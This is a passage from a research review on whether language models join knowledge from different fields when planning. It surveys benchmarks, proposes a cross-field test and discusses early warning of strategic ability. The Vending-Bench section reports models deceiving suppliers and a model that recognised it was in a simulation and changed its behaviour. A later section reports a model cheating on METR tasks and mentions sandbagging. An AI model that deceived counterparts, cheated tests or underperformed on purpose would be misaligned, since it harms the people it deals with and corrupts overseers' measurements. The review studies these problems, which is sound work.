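A chemistry study suggests that turning knowledge into rules can be harder than planning with them. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026) covers working backwards from a desired molecule to the reactions and ingredients that could produce it. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 solved every task when the researchers divided the work into stages, but all of them scored 0% when they had to go straight from standard chemical notation to a complete PDDL problem. The task required knowledge from only one field and made clear which one. Tests based on travel or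 business planning can leave more for the model to supply.

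## Do models bring in separate fields when the task does not name them?

Someone who asks for help getting a violin to Oslo probably won't mention wildlife law, because knowing that it matters is part of the answer. The planner has to notice that the law is relevant before combining it with anything else. Models don't have to do this in formal planning problems, which state every rule, or in multi-hop questions, which name the relations to follow. They may have to in open-ended work, such as arranging a trip, running a business or looking for a new treatment. Tests of such work are therefore the closest existing evidence on whether models join separate fields unprompted, although several tests that look open-ended give the model more of the relevant information than they seem to.

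### Trips with every fact in the prompt

Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *NATURAL PLAN*, tested models on 3,600 everyday planning problems. The model has to order visits to European cities, fit meetings with friends into a day, or find a free slot in several people's calendars. The prompt includes flight connections and driving times from Google's services, so the model has nothing to look up.

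In one example, a traveller has 14 days and wants to spend 7 in Reykjavik, 4 in London and 5 in Bucharest, and to meet a friend in Bucharest between day 10 and day 14. Direct flights connect only Reykjavik with London and London with Bucharest. The stays add up to 16 days, so the plan works only if each flight day counts towards both cities. That puts the traveller in Reykjavik on days 1–7, London on days 7–10 and Bucharest on days 10–14. This counting rule is about the only thing the problem leaves unstated, and a model could pick it up from the five solved examples in the prompt.

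Even so, all five 2024 models that the researchers tested scored below 5% on trips with ten cities. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports scores for newer models, based on three runs of 50 problems per task.

| Model | Calendars | Meetings | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2024 score on each task | 48.9% | 47.0% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9% | 85.3% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0% | 84.4% | 98.4% |

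GPT-5.4's low trip score may come from misreading the problems, perhaps by not counting flight days twice, or from the AI grader rejecting good answers. Poor planning seems an unlikely cause, because the score was still only 3.3% when the researchers had the model translate the problems for a classical planner, which does the searching itself. The researchers regard the benchmark as saturated, meaning that strong models have little left to gain on it. The task requires models to bring in almost no knowledge, so the scores, high or low, reveal little about whether they do so.

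### The unwritten rules of a holiday

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves more for the model to find. Each request gives a starting point, dates, a budget and sometimes preferences such as a type of food. The model uses tools to search nearly four million records for flights, restaurants, attractions and places to stay. A program checks the finished plan against the request and against eight "commonsense" rules that are not in the request. For example, the traveller should not visit the same restaurant twice, and must stay at least as many nights as the accommodation requires.

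GPT-4 Turbo produced an acceptable plan for 0.6% of requests. When the researchers gave it the relevant records, so that it only had to plan, it produced one for 4.4%. People took about 12 minutes to write each reference plan.

The minimum-stay rule is the benchmark's closest parallel to the violin's permit. The accommodation records state the minimum, but the model has to notice that it restricts the itinerary. Even with the records supplied, GPT-4 Turbo followed this rule in only 29% to 37% of its plans, depending on the difficulty of the request, though it never repeated an attraction. The model may have failed to notice the minimum-stay rule, or it may have found the rule harder to follow, since a minimum stay affects several days at once and a repeated attraction is easy to avoid.

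A low score on whole plans does not by itself establish that models have a separate difficulty with combining rules, although Xie and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that models fail to consider all the constraints together. The error rate on individual rules accounts for much of the result. With the records supplied, GPT-4 Turbo satisfied 80.4% of the commonsense rules on one set of requests. If it had broken rules independently and at the same rate, it would have satisfied all eight in 0.804⁸ of its plans, or about 17%. The actual figure was 17.2%, though the match is partly luck because the rules differed widely in difficulty.

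Scores have since risen sharply, mostly through software that organises the work for the model. *ATLAS* (2025), a system of several cooperating agents, reached 35.0% on the 1,000 test requests, compared with 22.7% for a simpler method. *TriFlow* (2025) reached 91.1% with GPT-4o on the 180 validation requests. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) reached 91.7% on the same 180 requests when the system had to collect the information, and 94.4% when it already had the information. Direct prompting scored 0.6% in that comparison.

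Behavior Forest splits each trip into transport, accommodation, dining and attractions, and plans each part separately. A shared budget connects the parts, and the software rejects combinations that break a joint constraint. The designers therefore decided in advance what matters on a trip and how those things affect one another. This makes it a better travel planner, but its score is weak evidence that the model would notice the same things by itself.

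Models with less assistance have also improved, though there is less evidence for this. Wizwand's *Planning on TravelPlanner (Pass@1)*, a table that collects results from other sources, lists 38.7% for GPT-5-Chat with direct prompting and 59.3% for the best system built on the same model.

*TREK* (2026), a newer travel benchmark, tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.6, which produced a fully feasible plan for only 46.2% of 533 solvable tasks.

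| What the plan had to get right | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Contains no invented information | 94.9% |
| The traveller could physically carry it out | 86.3% |
| Meets all the traveller's stated and unstated needs | 50.7% |

The model also correctly refused 97.0% of impossible requests. Its main weakness was satisfying the traveller. This fits the idea that noticing what matters is harder than making the steps fit together, but the 50.7% score does not isolate noticing because it combines stated and unstated needs. Leaving out a city the traveller asked for counts as the same kind of failure as overlooking something the traveller only implied.

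### When outside knowledge counts as a mistake

*ItinBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests trip planning with data on 500 restaurants, 105 hotels and 322 attractions in Philadelphia, along with ratings drawn from tens of thousands of customer reviews. Each request contains 6 to 10 preferences, such as a history-oriented trip with good-value Italian food. Most versions of the task also require a second kind of thinking, because the model has to keep the travel distance short.

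The models were all from 2024, so the absolute scores are out of date. The comparisons between versions are more useful. A plan counted as valid if it was complete, used only places from the data and met enough of the preferences.

| Version of the task | Valid plans, OpenAI's o1 | Valid plans, Mistral Large | Extra distance, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data, no request for a short route | 18% | 2% | 24.0% |
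| All the data, short route requested | 4% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Only places that match the preferences, short route requested | 42% | 66.7% | 7.5% |

Asking o1 for a short route made its routes much better but its choice of places worse. Wang and colleagues report a similar trade-off in all the models. The first two rows each come from a single run of 100 requests, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 18 valid plans to 4 is unlikely to be chance. Filtering the places in advance helped far more than anything else, so much of the difficulty was in telling relevant places from irrelevant ones, even though the request named every preference.

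The results for o1 contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models plan shorter routes only if the prompt states in words which places are close together. The extra distance in o1's routes fell from 24.0% to 9.1% before the prompt included this information, and only to 7.5% afterwards.

A simple program that filters the places and then keeps choosing the nearest one produced valid plans every time, with 9.2% extra distance. The program had no information about Philadelphia, food or history beyond the data, so a perfect score on the checks requires no outside knowledge. Route planning is better described as a separate skill than as a distant field.

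ItinBench and TravelPlanner also fail any plan that includes a place missing from the supplied data, because the checking program cannot distinguish a real restaurant from an invented one. When o1 had the filtered data, 30% of its plans included at least one place from outside it. Some of those places may have been good suggestions. The rule makes scoring reliable, but it penalises the use of outside knowledge, which a test of cross-field composition would need to reward.

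### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) leaves more decisions open to the model, which runs a simulated vending machine business. The designers kept each part of the job very simple because they wanted to measure whether a model stays coherent over a long period.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts for a simulated year. The model starts with $500, and its score is the money it has at the end. Epoch AI's description of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, lists inventory, pricing, negotiation with suppliers and daily fees among the things the model must manage. Some suppliers act against the model's interests. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of about $15,500. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second with about $14,400 and reports about $10,500 for Grok 4.7 and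 $9,200 for Opus 5.5.

A good strategy could make an estimated $63,000, about four times Astra's total, so the test still has plenty of room at the top.

The simulation supplies the machine, the money and the replies to emails. The model has to supply its own knowledge of how to price goods, when to reorder and how to bargain, and to notice which of these matters on a given day without being told. But these skills all belong to running a shop, and any retail handbook would cover them together. A model that does well has combined several kinds of business knowledge, not knowledge from distant fields.

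A model could also finish with a higher balance than a rival by cheating more successfully, with no better grasp of retail. Andon Labs found that all three newly tested models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, argues that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed, and it also measures separate parts of the operation.

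A later result adds the problem of contamination. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. The model recognised that it was in a simulation and recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product has a price sensitivity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices.

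The model's suspicions were partly right, since the test does include dishonest and failing suppliers. What it remembered evidently did not produce a high score and may have made it too cautious. Contamination usually raises scores, but here the model's low rank may reflect its response to being tested more than its business knowledge.

### Businesses that the models invent

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* removes most of the remaining hints. Models think up their own businesses and run them with real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first round, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a bank account, a website and an email address, and no human could help. The product had to be something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

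All 15 businesses lost money. Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales, because it spent so little. One of the other businesses, which offered funeral programmes on the same day, made two sales and lost $503.

Printing for a funeral at short notice arguably combines separate kinds of knowledge, and no prompt suggested it. But profit over 77 hours is a very poor measure of composition, because new businesses rarely make money in their first three days and the ranking favoured the model that did least. Learning anything about composition would require examining the ideas themselves and checking whether similar businesses already existed.

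Across these tests, the model has to supply more as the task becomes more open, while the score becomes harder to interpret.

| Test | What the task supplies | What the model must bring | Distant fields? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATURAL PLAN | Flights, travel times and calendars | Almost nothing | No |
| TravelPlanner | Searchable travel records | Unstated rules of sensible travel | No |
| ItinBench | Places, ratings and locations | A way to choose and order them | No |
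| Vending-Bench 2 | A machine, money and suppliers' replies | Pricing, stock control and bargaining | No, all retail |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Money, accounts and tools | The business idea and how to run it | Possible, but the score doesn't measure it |

AgentCoMa's questions about carpets and viruses are short, but some are a cleaner test than any of these of whether a model notices a relevant fact, because a wrong answer can show which fact the model missed.

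### Linking literatures that never meet

In scientific discovery, the joined facts sometimes come from separate bodies of writing. The standard example is Don Swanson's 1986 hypothesis linking fish oil to Raynaud's disease through blood viscosity. Anyone who read both literatures could have made the link, but apparently nobody had.

This has the form of a two-hop chain with B as the bridge. The difficulty depends on how much of the chain the searcher starts with. Researchers of such links distinguish closed discovery, in which someone already suspects that A and C are connected and looks for the bridge, from open discovery, in which they start from C alone. Closed discovery resembles a multi-hop question with its last item filled in, while open discovery is much closer to the violin request because nobody has said which other literature to read.

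The number of possible links grows quickly in open discovery. Suppose papers on Raynaud's disease mention 50 bodily factors, and papers on each factor mention 100 foods, drugs or other influences. That gives up to 5,000 paths from the disease to something that might affect it, and most of them are not useful. The medical papers used to train a language model probably cover every one of these factors, but the model still has to pick out the few paths worth testing, just as a planner has to pick out wildlife law from hundreds of things that have some connection with violins.

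Swanson's examples no longer work as tests, because thousands of later texts discuss them and a model can recall the link. A fair test needs a link that people established only after the model's training data ended, or one they have not yet published.

In early 2025, Google's AI co-scientist, a set of cooperating agents built on its Gemini models, proposed an explanation that José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had already confirmed in the laboratory but not yet published. The group had studied how certain pieces of parasitic DNA spread between many species of bacteria. The DNA travels inside virus shells and picks up tails from different viruses, which let it enter different bacteria. Given the question and some background, the system ranked this explanation first among its hypotheses.

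The system could not have recalled the unpublished result, but it could draw on the group's 2023 paper about the same family of DNA taking tails from viruses, which left much less to infer. The scientists also chose the question, and both halves of the answer came from the same specialty. This case is good evidence that a model can combine published findings into a hypothesis that experts consider right, but much weaker evidence that it can find the relevant field unprompted.

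In the same project, the system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in laboratory tests. This is closer to Swanson's kind of link because it connects a drug developed for one purpose with a different disease. Here too, people named the disease and specialists helped decide which suggestions to test. These results also don't show that the drugs would work in patients.

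Neither case gives a success rate. Three confirmed links would be much less impressive if a system had proposed five hundred and people had tested the most promising ones than if it had proposed only five. To calculate a rate, researchers would have to fix the list of questions in advance, keep every proposal and count the failures. They would also have to search older literature for each successful link, because a link that already appears in a forgotten paper would count as recall rather than discovery.

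Human guidance is easier to check if the researchers publish their full exchanges with the system, because readers can then see who first mentioned the second field. If a scientist's opening question mentions only a circulatory disease and the model brings up fish oil, the model has made the choice that Swanson made. It has less to do if the question already asks about diet, because it only has to find the link through blood viscosity.

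## How could cross-field planning be tested directly?

A direct test would have to show whether a model knows each fact, notices which facts matter and can fit them into a working plan, and whether this gets harder when the facts come from distant fields. No test described so far does all of that. The design below is this reference's own proposal, and it combines published methods, most of them from those tests. Nobody has run it, and the scores in the worked example are invented.

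### Two tasks with the same plan

The test uses pairs of tasks whose plans have the same structure. One task draws its facts from a single field, and the other draws them from fields that texts seldom mention together. (IsoSci's pairs also share their solution steps, but each of its problems stays within one science.)

The violin's journey can be the cross-field task. The paired single-field task could be about a gardener who must exhibit a plant on 30 March. The plant needs 30 days in its final pot, then 1 day of cooling, then 2 days in the hall to recover from the move.

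| Step | Violin (several fields) | Plant (gardening only) | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Concert | Flower show | 30 March |
| 2 days earlier | The violin arrives and starts to acclimatise | The plant arrives and starts to recover | 28 March |
| 1 day before that | The violin leaves home | The cooling starts | 27 March |
| 30 days before that | The permit application goes in | The plant goes into its final pot | 25 February |

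The arithmetic is identical, so a difference in success must come from the facts themselves or from the distance between their fields. A model may do better with gardening facts than with trade permits. To rule out this explanation, researchers could use every fact twice, once in a cross-field task and once in a single-field task, so that both conditions contain the same facts overall. The permit rule would appear once alongside the physics of wood and once in a task made up entirely of trade rules. The acclimatisation time would appear again in a task that is only about wood.

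### Testing the facts alone, and removing the hints

Researchers can't change how long a real permit takes, so they should base the tasks on a handbook of several hundred invented rules on many subjects and give it to the model with every task. The permit rule would name the protected wood without mentioning violins, so the model could not find the rule just by matching words.

The researchers would also ask the model about each fact on its own, in a separate session and in several wordings. They need to ask both how long the permit takes and when the traveller must have it, because a model could answer only the first correctly.

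Each task has two versions. In one task, the uncued version states only that a violinist whose instrument has a Brazilian rosewood fingerboard must play in Oslo on 30 March. The cued version adds an instruction to use the rules on permits, wood and transport. A model that does well only with the cue can combine the facts but fails to identify them as relevant on its own.

The handbook makes noticing a relevant rule easier than in real life, where nobody gives the planner a list of possible rules. A smaller set of tasks could rely on the model's own knowledge and change the request instead of the rules. For example, if the request changes the only protected wood from Brazilian rosewood in the violin to pernambuco in the bow, the plan should no longer include a permit, because finished bows are exempt.

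### Changing one fact

Suppose the handbook gives the permit time as 45 days instead of 30. The latest application date must move to 10 February, and the rest of the plan must stay the same. A wrong date gives a good idea of what the model did.

| Latest application date in the new plan | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 10 February | The model used the new time and counted back from the departure |
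| 13 February | It used the new time but counted back from the concert |
| 25 February | It recalled the old plan or ignored the change |

If the date moves by exactly 15 days and the other dates stay the same, the permit time almost certainly helped to determine it. The two requests differ only in the permit time, so a remembered checklist or a cautious habit would produce the same date both times. A lucky guess could be right once but is unlikely to be right in both versions.

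Changing the time the wood needs to acclimatise is even more informative. If the violin needs 4 days instead of 2, it must leave by 25 March, and the latest application date moves to 23 February. The permit rules are the same, but the legal deadline depends on a fact about wood, which is the kind of link between fields that the test is meant to measure. The researchers should also change something irrelevant, such as the price of the concert tickets, to catch models that alter their plans whenever the wording changes.

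In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues developed this approach for ten existing data sets. They made small manual edits that usually changed the right answer, and counted a model as consistent only if it got every version of a question right. Each edit must change only the intended detail. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses an automatic check that accepts an edit only if it replaces one value and leaves the rest of the statement intact.

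Recent models still fail tests of this kind. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, altered 30 well-known riddles so that the trick no longer applied. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions.

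The researchers also measured how well each model could continue a riddle word for word from its opening. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. This is consistent with the models recalling answers, but none of them used extended reasoning, which might have helped them detect the change. The older *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found performance losses that often exceeded 60% on 158 pairs of simple problems with one altered condition.

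Passing is weaker evidence than failing. Gardner and colleagues point out that their edits can reveal a model's errors but can't confirm that it would handle every other change. A model that fills in a remembered template for counting back from a deadline would also arrive at 10 February. Single-fact changes can therefore rule out recall of a whole plan, but not the use of a familiar template. The cross-field tasks help rule that out, especially those where the model has to work out for itself which stages to include in the subtraction.

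### The cross-field penalty

The main result would be the cross-field penalty, which is the subtraction gap on cross-field tasks minus the gap on matched single-field tasks. The subtraction gap is the share of tasks with every fact known minus the share with a correct plan.

| | All facts known | Plan right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across fields | 90% | 76% | 14 points |
| Within a field | 90% | 84% | 6 points |

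In this example the penalty is 14 − 6, or 8 points. The 6-point gap within a field measures the ordinary difficulty of joining facts and ordering steps, which is also present in cross-field tasks. Without this baseline, which AgentCoMa lacks, a researcher might attribute all 14 points to the distance between fields.

The researchers should calculate the penalty separately for the cued and uncued versions. If the penalty were 2 points with cues and 8 points without them, most of the difficulty would be noticing the second field.

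### How many tasks are enough?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts standard statistical formulas to tests of language models. For two independent sets of tasks, with one answer to each task, the number needed in each set is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ *δ*²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *δ* is the difference to detect. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 sets an 80% chance, called the test's power, of detecting a difference of size *δ*. With success rates of 84% and 76%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.134 + 0.182) ÷ 0.0064, or about 390 tasks per condition. This calculation treats the 90% scores on the separate facts as exact.

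With only 180 tasks per condition, the margin of error would be about 8 points, as large as the penalty, so the test would miss a real penalty of that size about half the time.

Pairing tasks that share a plan structure reduces the number needed. Some structures are harder than others, so a model that fails one task in a pair is more likely to fail the other. Comparing results within each pair removes much of this variation in difficulty. About 270 pairs are enough if the correlation between paired results is 0.3, and just under 200 if it is 0.5.

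Repeated answers help too, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, this random variation is usually larger than the variation due to the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the models' results by question and averaging repeated answers cut the detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The reduction would probably be smaller here, because the two tasks in a pair are different questions.

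Noise in the scores for separate facts raises the number of tasks needed. If errors on the facts were unrelated to errors in the plans, the test would need about 610 tasks instead of 390. The real increase should be smaller, because a model that lacks a fact will usually get the plan wrong too, and the two errors then partly cancel. A pilot study could measure how much they cancel.

A bigger danger is to count near-copies as separate tasks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small maths model on 100 problems. The standard deviation of its score was 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates. The usual correction divides the number of tasks by

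1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of variants per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. In Qiu's maths problems *ρ* was about 0.74. At that value, 390 tasks made from 39 templates would be worth only about 51 independent ones. For coding tasks from the same software project, *ρ* was only about 0.04, and the same 390 would be worth about 290. The original violin task and its edited versions should certainly count as one task.

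A test with hundreds of tasks that all join wildlife law to the physics of wood would be weak evidence of how well a model joins other fields. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. A claim about cross-field planning in general requires the second, which is harder to estimate.

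The usual error bars are too narrow for small groups of tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets all 20 questions right, for example, the usual formula gives an error bar of zero width, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 84% to 100%.

Comparing many models makes it more likely that some difference will look real by chance. *evalci* (2026) re-analyses a public ranking and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

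### Choosing fields and matching difficulty

Researchers have no agreed measure of how far apart two fields are. Gong and colleagues used embeddings to find the closest fields, and the same calculation could find distant ones. But the test needs particular facts that nobody has linked, and this calculation compares only whole fields. Researchers would also have to search large text collections for any existing link between the facts they choose.

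A test would be better if it included pairs of fields at several distances instead of dividing them into near and far. If distance causes the penalty, the penalty should grow as the fields get further apart, whichever measure of distance the researchers use. A penalty that appeared when they measured distance with embeddings but not with text searches would be hard to trust.

Matching the difficulty of the tasks is no easier, because people are poor judges of what is hard for models. NIST analyzed 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found only a weak relationship between the difficulty question writers assigned and the difficulty for the models. Using models as judges doesn't fully solve this. Abdaljalil and colleagues had three models rate candidate pairs on difficulty and other criteria, and rejected about half, but some mismatched pairs still got into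 IsoSci.

Trial runs are more reliable. Researchers could give the cued versions to several pilot models and drop pairs in which one task contains a confusing sentence or an awkward calculation. They should not drop a pair just because the cross-field task is harder, since that could remove the effect they want to measure. The final comparison should exclude the pilot models.

### Grading plans that differ

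A program can do most of the grading, as validators do for formal planning problems. The model would return a list of actions with dates, and the program would check them against the handbook's rules. The program should accept any valid choice and order of steps, as in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*.

The test should ask for the latest safe date for each step. Otherwise, an application on 1 February would satisfy both the 30-day and the 45-day permit rule, and a model that always chose early dates would pass without using either.

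Some valid plans will surprise the people who wrote the task. A model might suggest borrowing a violin in Oslo, which would let the musician play the concert without a permit. Fascendini and colleagues found unexpected answers that worked for some of their riddles and counted them as correct. To rule out borrowing, the request could say that the musician must play this particular violin. Human reviewers should check a sample of rejected plans for other loopholes before the scored test begins.

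If the model writes its plan as ordinary text, another model may have to grade it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction for the grader's mistakes:

true success rate = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *p* is the share of plans the grader accepts, *q*₁ is the share of good plans it accepts, and *q*₀ is the share of bad plans it rejects. Researchers estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ from plans that people have also graded.

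Each condition needs its own human-graded sample, because the grader may judge cross-field plans less accurately than single-field ones, and a single correction for the whole test would miss that difference. Suppose that 84% of plans are good in both conditions, but the grader accepts 95% of the good single-field plans and only 85% of the good cross-field ones. Even if it accepts bad plans at the same rate in both conditions, cross-field plans will score more than 8 points lower despite being equally good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a similar warning about using one correction for different models.

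The choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add further uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that error estimates that ignored these choices were 53–70% too small in two applications.

### When the scale creates the penalty

If a model gets nearly everything right in both conditions, the penalty will be close to zero whether or not distance matters. The violin task, with its three subtractions, is probably too easy in the cued version, given how well current models plan. Longer plans with more interacting rules would make any difference easier to detect.

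Scores near 100% can also exaggerate an effect. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) examined how the effect of model size varied with another factor, which is also a difference between differences. When the researchers kept only models that scored below 90% in English, they concluded that roughly a quarter to a third of the original estimate came from scores being capped at 100%.

A difference between differences can even disappear when the scale changes, as the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows with simulated data. Suppose a model gets all the facts right in 95% of single-field tasks and plans correctly in 90%, while the figures for cross-field tasks are 80% and 65%. The gap between facts and planning is 5 points within a field and 15 points across fields, so the cross-field penalty is 10 points. On the log-odds scale, which replaces each rate *p* with log(*p*/(1 − *p*)),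 the two gaps are almost equal, at 0.75 and 0.77.

Neither scale is the correct one, so a penalty that appears on only one is weak evidence. In the main example, where the model knows the facts equally well in both conditions, the log-odds gaps are 1.04 across fields and 0.54 within a field. The penalty therefore appears on both scales, which is another reason to use the same facts in both conditions.

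### Keeping the tasks secret

Once the tasks are public, later models may train on them. Changing the numbers in a task keeps a model from reusing a memorized date, but not from reusing a memorized link between rosewood and permits. The researchers could publish the method and a few examples, and keep the combinations of fields used for scoring hidden.

According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST already runs a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot access, and outside experts can contribute data sets. Defense One (2026) reports that the programme is voluntary and starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it would have to expand to include planning. If researchers run a hidden test through a company's own service, the company receives the questions. Using new field combinations in each round would limit how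 much those questions reveal about later tests.

### Prompts, tools and time to think

The penalty will depend on the test conditions as well as the model. Even a mild instruction such as "consider any legal requirements" would turn an uncued task into a partly cued one. The researchers should therefore fix the wording in advance and test prompts with such hints as separate versions of the task.

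Web search wouldn't help the model find the handbook's invented rules, but in the tasks that use real facts, it could lead the model to an orchestra's touring checklist. Success with search would show that the model can produce a useful plan, but not that it made the link itself. The researchers should run the tasks that use real facts with and without search, and record what the model reads.

More time to think could shrink the penalty by letting a model go through the handbook rule by rule. That would improve its planning, but it is different from noticing the right rule at once. Reasoning models also don't do better on every test. Abdaljalil and colleagues found that o3-mini scored 19 points higher than GPT-4o-mini on GPQA-Diamond but 25 points lower on IsoSci, though answers cut off at the length limit may explain part of the IsoSci gap. It is best to measure the penalty at several reasoning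 budgets, with limits high enough that few answers are cut short, and to report the results for every budget.

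## Would a high score give early warning of strategic ability?

Strategic ability means pursuing a goal over many steps while anticipating obstacles and the reactions of other agents, such as people, companies or other AI systems. The violin plan has not required it so far, because the permit office always takes 30 days and nobody interferes. A strategic violinist would expect the office to slow down before a public holiday, ask the orchestra for a supporting letter, and arrange to borrow a violin in case the permit never comes.

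AI safety researchers watch for strategic ability because a model with a harmful goal could use it against the people who oversee it. Cross-field composition looks like a possible warning sign because strategic plans need knowledge from several fields. The violinist's plan requires knowledge of trade law and the physics of wood, some sense of how offices work in practice, and a good guess about what an orchestra manager will agree to. A model that can't combine these can't make the plan, so the skill of combining them should appear before full strategic ability.

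This argument shows only that the ability to join knowledge from unrelated fields can't appear later than strategic ability. If both first appear in the same new model, the score gives no warning.

### Passing proves less than failing

Suppose that strategic ability really does require joining, so that every model with the ability passes a cross-field test. A model that fails the test then lacks the ability. The value of a pass depends on how many models without the ability also pass. Let *P* be the chance, before the test, that a new model has strategic ability, and let *q* be the share of non-strategic models that pass. Then

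chance after a pass = *P* ÷ (*P* + (1 − *P*)*q*)

If *P* is 10%, the results are as follows.

| Share of non-strategic models that pass | Chance of strategic ability after a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 11% |

A high score on an easy test would give little early warning of strategic ability. GPT-4o got 92.8% of the SOCRATES questions right when it could write out its steps, and few people would call it strategic. An early-warning test would need tasks that current models mostly fail, perhaps long plans with many interacting rules, made without hints about what knowledge to use. It would also have to get the model's best effort, because a model can fail through a bad prompt or by holding back on purpose.

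### Do the scores predict success on long tasks?

The best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks is the time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates it by fitting the same kind of curve that Ward and colleagues used for unwritten reasoning, but it lets models write, use tools and work through many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because many people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Such a task has many steps and obstacles, but usually no other agents.

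Models' time horizons have grown very quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, more than 20 times as long. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

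It is unclear how much of this growth comes from models getting better at joining knowledge. The original paper credits mainly greater reliability and the ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better logical reasoning and tool use. Logical reasoning may include some joining of facts, but most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which people often discuss together. A model's horizon could therefore grow a lot without the model joining knowledge from unrelated fields. A model that was very good at finding distant links could also have a short horizon, because small mistakes would spoil its longer plans.

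Researchers would need cross-field scores and time horizons for the same models to answer this question, and nobody has yet run a suitable cross-field test. Multi-hop scores are a poor substitute because they don't always rise from one model to the next. When models answered Ryan Greenblatt's multi-hop questions without writing out their steps, Claude Opus 4 scored higher than its successor, Opus 4.5.

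The horizons are also less precise than the chart suggests.

- Very long tasks are scarce. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite used in mid-2026 take people 16 hours or more, and METR called measurements above that length unreliable.
- Choices in the analysis matter more as models approach the top of the range. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.
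- Human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error in them, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any one model's horizon, but a warning about a particular new model depends on that model's horizon.

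Cheating can make a horizon almost meaningless. According to Metavert, METR could not give a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Cheating is not proof of strategic ability, because exploiting a loophole in a test can be quite simple. But a model that does it has pursued the goal in a way the testers did not intend, and readers cannot see that from a single number for task length.

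### From clean tasks to messy ones

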